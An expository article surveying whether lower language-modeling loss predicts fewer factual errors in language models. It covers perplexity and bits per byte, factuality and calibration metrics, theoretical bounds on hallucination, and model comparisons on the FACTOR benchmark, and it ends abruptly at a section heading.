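# Whether lower language modeling loss predicts fewer factual errors

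## What language modeling loss and factual error measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. Developers summarize how well a model does this in one number, the language modeling loss. These models also make factual errors, such as misstating people's birthplaces, inventing court cases and repeating old superstitions. People now use the word "hallucination" for all of these errors.

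Language modeling loss is convenient to use because nobody has to write questions or grade answers to compute it, and it falls predictably as developers use more computing power for training. Many researchers have used perplexity, which is the loss on another scale, as a stand-in for factuality. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) object in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* that many features of language affect perplexity, so it cannot be tied directly to factuality. Evaluating this objection requires careful definitions, because "perplexity" and "factual error" each refer to several different measurements.

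### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which *blue*, *green* or *clear* is likely and *refrigerator* is not. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the next token in the human-written text and adjusts the model to give that token a slightly higher probability. Nothing in this procedure marks which tokens state facts or whether those facts are true, so the model is trained to predict a misprinted date in the same way as a correct one.

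For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Because the exponential preserves order, loss and perplexity rank models the same way, provided the models are evaluated on the same tokens.

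Often they do not. One tokenizer may cut a page into 500 tokens and another into 700, and an average over 500 harder predictions is not comparable with an average over 700 easier ones. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, recommend dividing by something that belongs to the text itself. The usual choice is its length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (an unaccented English letter takes one). Converting nats to bits as well gives

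$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Bits per byte is an improvement, but it still depends on the tokenizer, contrary to how it is commonly described. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For such a model, bits per byte equals the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. For example, a vocabulary of 256 single bytes gives 1 × 8 = 8 bits per byte, while a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each gives ¼ × 16 = 4. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything. *Apples to Apples* (2026) points out that the same content can also take more bytes in one writing system than in another, which biases comparisons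 between languages. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, a benchmark for measuring perplexity, therefore treat bytes as a partial remedy and prefer to compare models that share a vocabulary.

### Three quantities called perplexity

The formula accepts any text, and researchers feed it three quite different kinds.

Unless qualified, "language modeling loss" usually means loss, or perplexity, on held-out human text, text that people wrote and developers kept out of the training data. Magnusson and colleagues remove every training document that shares a paragraph with the test text, since a model's loss on a passage it has already seen would be misleadingly low. The loss also depends heavily on which documents are chosen. *Paloma* covers 546 domains of English and computer code, from Wikipedia topics to individual discussion forums, because a model that fits one domain well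 may not fit another. A more typical example is the small validation set used for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Byte Language Models* (2026), it holds 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, academic papers, program code and Wikipedia articles. The average loss over such a mixture depends on how well the model predicts brackets and small talk as well as dates and names.

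Perplexity of the training documents measures how well the model predicts text it was trained on. It can fall to 1, at which point the model gives each successive token a probability of practically 1 and could recite the document from its opening words. A model that can recite a document may still be unable to answer questions about it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, give the example of an article on the film *Oppenheimer*. The article mentions, in a sentence that does not name the film, that Jennifer Lame handled the editing. A model can predict every word of that sentence from the words before it and still fail to name Lame when asked who edited *Oppenheimer*.

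Perplexity of the model's own output is computed over the tokens the model has just generated, rather than over human text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the methods it compares for detecting hallucinations. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the reasoning: higher perplexity indicates more uncertainty, and an uncertain answer is more likely to be false. However, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording, and only the former bears on whether the answer is true.

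Output perplexity is a tool for sorting one model's answers into safer and riskier ones, not a measure of how good the model is. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each word of a false sentence has an output perplexity of about 1.01 on that sentence, close to the best possible value of 1. So a finding that low-perplexity *answers* are more often true does not support the claim that low-perplexity *models* are more often right. The two are easy to confuse when both are described with the word "perplexity".

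### Four kinds of factual score

Factual recall is the share of factual questions a model gets right without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sort each answer into one of four grades. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect, and *a* for questions the model declined. Then

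$$\text{factual recall} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The guessing rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could have declined, out of all the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", which readers may mistake for the share of all answers that are false.

Factual precision applies to free text, where there is no fixed list of questions. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) break a generated biography into statements of one fact each and calculate the share supported by a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. They average this share over the prompts to which the model responded. They warn that the score ignores how much the model left out. For example, if a model goes from writing 30 claims per biography, 21 of them true, to writing 10 claims, 9 of them true, its precision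 rises from 70% to 90%, but each biography contains less than half as many true claims.

Resistance to imitative falsehoods is the share of questions on which a model avoids repeating a falsehood that is common in human writing, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of this kind, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A model with lower loss on human text may also reproduce the misconceptions in that text more often.

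A model can easily improve on one of these scores while getting worse on another. The table compares a made-up model with two altered versions of it on 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Factual recall | Guessing rate | Share of given answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Bolder version | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 53% |
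| More cautious version | 30 | 5 | 65 | 30% | 7% | 86% |

The bolder version has the highest recall but makes more than twice as many false statements as the original. The cautious version has the lowest recall and makes the fewest false statements. Jackson and colleagues combine correct and incorrect answers in an index, 100 × (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions, which here comes to 20, 5 and 25. The bolder version ranks last. Whether this ranking is right depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which no formula can determine. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and would be perfectly truthful by the standard of Lin and colleagues.

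The guessing rate can also rise when a model makes no more false statements than before. Suppose the original model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, and changes in no other way. It now answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its guessing rate rises from 33% to 50% because there are fewer questions it cannot answer. A study that relates loss to the guessing rate alone could therefore report more "hallucination" in a model that had only gained knowledge.

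### Calibration

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how likely it is to be right, and for that its probabilities have to mean something. A model is calibrated if they match the frequency with which it is right: of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% are correct. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out the usual measure, the expected calibration error. One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

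$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The result depends on the number of bins. A model that is confident in every answer, right or wrong, can also score well on easy questions.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a language model's calibration on the next token from its calibration on the meaning of an answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its confidence in the answer is the total probability of all wordings with that meaning, which can be estimated by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning.

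Calibration is more closely connected to the loss than any of the four factual scores are. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. This model could lower its loss just by becoming less confident. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong, the expected loss is 0.696 nats at 70% confidence and 0.673 nats at 60%, so training that minimizes loss pushes the model's confidence toward 60%.

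But a model can be calibrated and still have very little factual knowledge. Suppose it gives 10% to each of ten candidate birthplaces, and each is correct one time in ten. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name one place, it will be wrong nine times in ten.

### How a lower loss can go with a wrong answer

Two models read the sentence "The painter was born in the old city of Antwerp", which we assume is true and has one token per word. Nine of the ten tokens are ordinary and one names the birthplace. Model A is a little worse than Model B at ordinary English but knows more about the painter.

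| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the nine ordinary tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the true city | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the likeliest false city | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the city token | 0.92 | 1.90 |
| Mean loss over ten tokens | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity | 2.70 | 2.60 |

Model B has the lower loss and the lower perplexity. The sentence is 47 bytes long, so B also has fewer bits per byte, 0.293 compared with 0.304 for A. But if each model completes the sentence with its most likely word, A writes Antwerp and B writes a false city. If the word is instead drawn at random according to the probabilities, B would still write the false city twice as often as the true one.

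B's loss is 0.98 nats higher than A's on the city token but 0.15 nats lower on each of nine other tokens, a total gain of 1.35 nats that outweighs the mistake. When factual tokens are rarer, a smaller gain on each of the other tokens is enough. If one token in a hundred were factual, a gain of 0.01 nats on each of the others would outweigh the same mistake. Two measures that look only at the city token would both favor A: the answer loss, which is the loss on that token, and the answer margin, which compares the true city with its most likely rival.

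Even the probability of a correct answer depends on more than which fact the model chooses. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a multiple-choice question's correct answer into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, from choosing the right option among them, and from spelling that option out. Accuracy depends only on the choice among the options. A model may therefore lower its loss on correct answers by learning the format of the test, without getting any more questions right.

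The example proves that loss and factual recall *can* disagree, but not how often they do. There is a fair argument that they should mostly agree, because a model learns ordinary English and facts such as where painters were born from the same data and computing power. How often they disagree is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the loss is used for.

### Three senses of "predicts"

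The claim that loss predicts factual errors may mean that, of two different models, the one with lower loss makes fewer errors. How well this holds depends on which models are compared. If they range from tiny to huge, almost any measure of quality will put them in roughly the right order. It is much harder to tell which of two models with similar loss makes fewer errors, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

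The claim may instead be that a single model's factual errors fall as its loss falls during training. Researchers can test this on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The tokenizer and architecture stay fixed, which removes several of the problems above. But nearly everything else about the model changes during training, so loss and errors can move together for thousands of steps without either predicting how the other will change next.

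Forecasting asks for the most. If one knows the loss, can one state the error rate, and within what margin? Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, use a model of benchmark error that makes the difference from ranking clear:

$$y = f(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_D x_D + \varepsilon)$$

Here *y* is a model's error on a benchmark, the *x*'s are its losses on *D* different bodies of text, the *θ*'s are weights, *ε* is noise, and *f* is an increasing function. We can rank models without knowing the shape of *f* if we know the weights and the noise is modest. To forecast a model's error, we also need the shape, because the same drop in loss could remove half the errors where *f* is steep and hardly any where it is flat. Loss on encyclopedia articles may deserve a large weight and loss on program code almost none, in which case a plain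 average of the losses would predict error poorly even if the right combination would predict it well.

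## Mathematical results linking loss to false output

Theorems set upper and lower bounds on how often a model produces falsehoods, but none gives the error rate as a function of loss. The upper bound for a model with a given loss is very loose. The lower bound applies to models that fit their training text well. It depends mostly on the training data, and lowering the loss on the same data does not reduce it.

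### What a low loss guarantees

Treat human-written documents as random draws from a probability distribution $p$, and let $q$ be the model's distribution over the same documents. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. This unavoidable part is the entropy of the text, $H(p)$. Everything above it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text exactly:

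$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\ln q(x)] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

This follows from writing $-\ln q(x)$ as $-\ln p(x)+\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ and averaging over documents. The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimizing the expected loss is the same as minimizing the divergence, as *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) shows for next-token prediction. For documents of $n$ tokens, the divergence is $D = n\varepsilon$, where the excess loss $\varepsilon$ is the model's loss per token minus the entropy per token.

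Now let $E$ be the set of documents that contain a false statement. People write such documents with probability $p(E)$ and the model generates them with probability $q(E)$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the difference:

$$|q(E)-p(E)| \le \sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{n\varepsilon/2}$$

The version in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) has an extra factor of ln 2 under the root because it measures divergence in bits. The inequality holds for every set of documents, so it applies even if nobody knows which statements are false. It also implies that a perfect model, with zero divergence, would produce falsehoods exactly as often as the people who wrote the text.

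### Why the guarantee says little in practice

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.05 nats per token, which puts its perplexity about 5% above the best possible. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the divergence is 5 nats, and the bound on the difference between the model's rate of false passages and the human rate is √2.5, or about 1.58. This rules out nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, the divergence would have to be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.0002 nats per token. Nobody could verify that a model had reached this level, because the entropy of human text is unknown and a model's measured loss gives only an upper limit on it.

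If the human text contains no falsehoods, a sharper bound than Pinsker's inequality is $q(E)\le 1-e^{-D}$. (Sorting all documents into "true" and "false" cannot increase the divergence, and the divergence between the two sorted distributions is $-\ln(1-q(E))$.) But at a divergence of 5 nats, this bound still allows the model to produce falsehoods 99.3% of the time, and guaranteeing at most 10% requires an excess loss of about 0.001 nats per token or less. No inequality that uses only the divergence can do better, because some models reach this bound exactly. For example, a program could write like the error-free text 1% of the time and otherwise produce falsehoods. It would give each true document one hundredth of its probability in the error-free text, so its loss would exceed the minimum by ln 100, or 4.6 nats per document.

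Two language models can have nearly the same loss per token even if one almost always produces falsehoods and the other almost never does. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) describes altering a model that hallucinates so that it outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time. The altered model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its loss is at most 4.6 nats per document higher, or 0.0046 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens.

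Nobody trains models like these two, but a bound that covers every possible model has to allow for them. Models produced by ordinary training may behave much better. In an experiment in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), the divergence over whole sequences, which generally grows with their length, was large, yet the trained model still gave good answers enough probability that sampling several and keeping the best one worked. However, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that real models can drift far from human text when they generate at length. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long outputs. For a perfect model the two numbers would be equal. This drift is in the model's uncertainty over words and need not involve false statements, but it shows that a respectable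 loss did not keep generated text close to human text.

The guarantee is better for short answers. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers a model that continues a real human text for *k* tokens. Averaged over all positions in the text, the limit is $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$, regardless of the document's length. At an excess of 0.05 nats, the limit is 0.16 for one token and 0.35 for five, so the model's error rate on a five-token answer could still be 35 percentage points above that of the text.

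Cao and Vempala also prove a converse. If the model's continuations and human ones fail some test at rates that differ by α, then a modified model exists whose loss is at least $\alpha^2/4k$ lower per token, where k is the length of the continuation in tokens. A model that produces more falsehoods than human text does can therefore always be modified to lower its loss, but the reduction may be very small. For 10 percentage points of additional falsehoods in 20-token continuations, the guaranteed reduction is 0.000125 nats per token.

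From this they derive a more optimistic theorem. Minimizing the loss over large enough networks yields a model whose continuations no test of limited size can distinguish from human text. They suggest that the theorem covers multi-step arithmetic, since a small network can check each derivation. But a test that checks birthdays would have to contain them, and the model size in the theorem grows with the size of the test. The theorem also concerns the expected loss over all text that people might write, whereas a real model learns from a finite sample of it.

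All these guarantees apply to a raw model that generates text by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. The bounds on whole documents also require the model to start without a prompt. Chatbots rarely meet these conditions. Developers train them further after next-token prediction, often make them favor likely tokens, and have them answer questions whose frequencies differ from those in web text. The difference in frequencies matters a great deal because the total divergence includes an average over opening passages, weighted by how often people write them. A total of only 0.02 nats is compatible with a divergence of 20 nats after an opening that appears in one document in a thousand, so a low total gives no useful bound on errors for a user who asks about that topic.

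### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and Vempala, with two colleagues at OpenAI, look for a minimum error rate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025). They start from the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, and make it precise by turning any language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones.

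Divide all plausible responses into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then construct a test. Half of its items are valid responses drawn from the text, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$. The classifier accepts a response if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong, then the share of errors in the model's own output satisfies

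$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of classifier mistake. In the first, the classifier accepts an error. That error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. In the second, the classifier rejects valid responses that together make up a share $b$ of human text, and therefore $b/2$ of the test. A well-calibrated model assigns all the rejected responses, valid responses and errors alike, a total probability of about $b$, or at least $b-\delta$. Each valid response among them receives at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together receive at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the probability falls on errors.

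A question about a person's birthday can be used to check the formula. Without leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose people always answer with the date and the model, which has no information, gives each date a probability of 1/365. That probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every response and is wrong on the valid half of the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

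The correction δ measures calibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the probability that human text gives to the accepted responses, $p(A)$, and the probability that the model gives them, $q(A)$. Kalai and colleagues connect it to the loss by multiplying the model's probabilities for all accepted responses by a factor $s$ and rescaling so that everything sums to 1. This changes the loss by

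$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,q(A)\bigr)$$

The slope of this expression at $s=1$ is $q(A)-p(A)$, whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment to $s$ in the right direction lowers the loss, so a model that can represent such adjustments and has reached a minimum of the loss should have a small δ.

It is harder to say how small δ is, since the loss is not very sensitive to it. Suppose accepted responses make up 80% of human text and 90% of the model's output. Correcting this gap of 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.044 nats per response, which may be spread over many tokens. Yet the same gap could lower the minimum error rate by ten percentage points.

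### Facts seen once in training

The formula is useful only if one can work out how often the classifier must fail. Kalai and colleagues do this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so nobody could infer one from the others. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and that "I don't know" is also valid. If a question never appeared with an answer in training, the model cannot tell the right answer from the others on the list.

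To estimate how often such questions arise, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large random sample have appeared exactly once so far, then the chance that the next one will be new is also about a fifth. They call the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once the singleton rate, *sr*. With *N* training examples and at least $|E|$ wrong answers to each question, the minimum error rate is, with probability of at least 99%,

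$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and ten million training examples, the corrections are 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 15%, minus δ. With ten thousand examples, the second correction is 90 percentage points, so the minimum falls below zero and is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that shows how close the bound is to the best possible. It memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly on the other questions, except that it declines as often as people do. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in the birthday example is at most about 20.4%.

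The earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala has no prompts and no option to decline. Each document contains at most one fact, and with probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents. The theorem requires that all facts absent from training look equally likely. Their example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich where and why. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. Models have invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suspect causes such as a lack of capacity.

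OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread as claiming otherwise. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts human text poorly. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the result as one about pretrained models and content that they cannot classify as valid or invalid. These formulas come from the September 2025 version of the paper. A later version for *Nature*, which Georgia Tech announced under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, emphasizes scoring that rewards guessing.

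### Whether the minimum falls with the loss

For arbitrary facts, the minimum given by the formula does not fall when a model reaches a lower loss on the same training data.

| Term | What determines it | Effect of a lower loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | Training data | None |
| Correction for the number of wrong answers | Type of question | None |
| Correction for sample size | Training data | None |
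| Calibration gap δ | Model | Usually shrinks, which raises the minimum |

The last row is the surprising one. As training improves calibration, δ shrinks, and the minimum error rate rises toward the singleton rate.

The error rate can fall even as its theoretical minimum rises. At the start of training, a model gets nearly every birthday wrong, so its error rate is far above a minimum of 15% or 20%. As it memorizes the birthdays in its training data, its loss and error rate fall together. The theorem implies only that the error rate stops falling at some point. Adding data that repeats rare facts can move that point by reducing the singleton rate, and would probably lower the loss too.

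Beyond this point, the loss can rise while errors fall. Suppose people always answer questions about birthdays, and 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays were not in the training data. A calibrated model guesses on these and has an error rate of 19.9%. If it is then trained to decline these questions 99% of the time, its error rate falls to 0.2%. But it now gives the true date on them one hundredth of the probability it did before, so its average loss per answer rises by 0.92 nats. The theorem still holds, because δ has grown to 0.198 and cancels nearly all of the singleton rate. If each answer belongs to a document of 1,000 tokens, the loss rises by only 0.0009 nats per token, which would be hard to notice.

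Some errors come from a model's limitations rather than missing facts, and a better model can lower the minimum rate of these errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and were common in the 1980s and 1990s. Asked to finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", a trigram model bases its prediction on the same two words, "out of", in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right, and it will also have a lower loss on such sentences.

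These assumptions simplify real conditions in ways that could understate or overstate errors. Real training text contains falsehoods and can state the same fact in many wordings, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase errors. But many facts follow partial patterns that a model can learn, which could reduce errors, and Kalai and Vempala mention that documents with several facts might make hallucination less likely.

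Calibration is the assumption with the most direct evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, the theorems require calibration over the contents of freely generated statements, and Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring this takes too much computation for many models.

The bound also assumes that the model's answers are drawn at random. Suppose people reply "I don't know" to 10% of questions about birthdays. For an unseen birthday, the calibrated model gives 10% to "I don't know" and about 0.25% to each date. A program that always picked the most probable complete response would decline every time and make no errors on these questions, although the model and its loss would be unchanged. Real systems choose one token at a time, so they cannot simply do this, but the example shows that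 the singleton rate is not a minimum error rate for every product built on a calibrated model.

### Wrong answers with almost no loss

Loss can also fail to predict errors for reasons other than the statistics of rare facts. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that certain models must fail on some inputs for which their loss is close to zero. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones, and they compute the loss only on the copy, so it is a kind of answer loss.

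The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the common type of language model, provided their method of representing token positions meets a technical condition that most current methods satisfy. Suppose such a model correctly copies every initial piece of some infinite string and always gives the right digit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below one half. Then, at every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string wrongly, although its loss on that string is at most slightly above $-\ln(1-\gamma)$. If the model gives every correct digit of the original string a probability of 1, the loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

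The second string differs from the first in a single digit. In a long enough input, changing one digit barely affects such a model's probabilities, so it copies the original string instead. Only the changed digit receives a low probability, and averaging over *N* digits makes its contribution to the loss negligible. For example, suppose the input is 999 zeros followed by a one, and the model gives 0.9999 to a zero at every position. Its loss on the correct copy is 0.0093 nats and its perplexity 1.009, yet it gets the last digit wrong. The loss on the painter's birthplace was similarly averaged with the loss on ordinary words, but here every token belongs to the answer. Restricting the loss to the answer therefore helps less when the answer is long.

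Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of 0s and strings of 0s that end in a 1. They used Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 digits. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

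The theorem is limited evidence about factual errors. No real model copies infinitely long strings, and the proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely digit. The proof shows that such inputs exist, but not how common they are. Most factual answers are only a few tokens long, so a wrong token affects their average loss much more than it would in a long string.

### Equal loss with different accuracy

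Averaging over tokens is not needed for loss and accuracy to disagree, as Veličković and colleagues show with questions that have two possible answers. They assume that a model has the same confidence *c* in every answer it gives, and that a share *a* of its answers is correct. Its loss is then

$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
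| Model D | 70% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Model C with corrected confidence | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Model C is right more often than Model D but has a much higher loss. Its loss on each wrong answer is 4.61 nats, because it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.01, and these mistakes account for nearly all of its loss. At a confidence of 0.99, a model would need an accuracy of 86.9% to match the loss of Model D. Veličković and colleagues solve the equation for *a* in this way to draw curves of equal loss. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed to keep the loss from rising also approaches 1.

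Loss can improve while accuracy falls if a model is initially less confident than it should be. With 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60, the loss is 0.55 nats. A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 makes twice as many errors but has a loss of 0.50 nats, so selecting models by loss would favor it.

Even among perfectly calibrated models, lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. It does when the models are better than chance and each is equally confident on every question, but real models are more confident on some questions than on others. Suppose one model is 75% confident on every question and right 75% of the time, for a loss of 0.56. Another is 98% confident on half of the questions and 50% confident on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Its accuracy is lower, at 74%, but its loss is only 0.40. The second model's confidence is a better guide to which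 answers to trust, which lowers its loss but does not affect its accuracy.

Veličković and colleagues also compared loss and accuracy in a small transformer trained to tell whether a string of up to 16 digits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, loss and an accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses because it was very confident, so each mistake added a lot to its loss.

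This experiment measured loss and accuracy on the same strings. Studies of factual errors often measure loss on general text and count errors on separate questions, so even the strong correlation on familiar lengths may not hold in those studies.

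## Comparisons across models of different size and family

The most direct way to test whether models with lower loss make fewer factual errors is to measure both in many fully trained models and compare the rankings. As expected, the rankings mostly agree for models of very different sizes and agree much less for models with similar losses. Some of the relevant studies did not measure loss on ordinary text, or did not test facts.

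### Choosing between true and altered sentences

Muhlgay and colleagues made the first direct comparison, using a test they named FACTOR. They start from a document such as a Wikipedia article and pick one sentence of at least ten words. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, writes false versions of it with as few changes as possible. For example, in one sentence, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. In one false version the date is 1987, and in another he declined the post. One program then discards versions that do not clearly contradict the original, and a second discards versions that read much less fluently. Three remain. When people checked a sample of the Wikipedia questions, they found that 97.6% of these versions were false and 94.0% were fluent.

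The model under test assigns probabilities to the four sentences, given the whole preceding article, without generating any text. It passes if the true sentence has the highest average log probability per token, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Because the four sentences share most of their words, skill at ordinary English makes little difference, and the score depends mainly on the altered words and the words after them. FACTOR accuracy is therefore close to the share of questions with a positive answer margin, except that FACTOR averages log probability over a whole sentence.

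Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 110 million to 66 billion parameters. (A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way.) They measured perplexity on 300 of the Wikipedia articles they had used to make the 2,994 Wikipedia questions. Using the same articles for both makes loss more likely to predict the score. Overall, the correlation between perplexity and score was high.

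Two pairs of models were exceptions. GPT-Neo-2.7B has a lower perplexity than OPT-2.7B (9.0 compared with 10.1, a difference of 0.12 nats), but their accuracies are 46.3% and 46.6%. With about 3,000 questions, a gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be chance, so this pair shows a clear difference in loss but no visible difference in accuracy. The second is a real reversal. GPT-J-6B, from the GPT-Neo family, has a lower perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 compared with 7.6) but also a lower accuracy (53.5% compared with 57.7%). This gap of 4.2 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Tokenization does not explain the reversal either, because both models use essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-2. However, their losses differ by only 0.03 nats, and OPT-66B has eleven times as many parameters.

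### True and false statements in generated text

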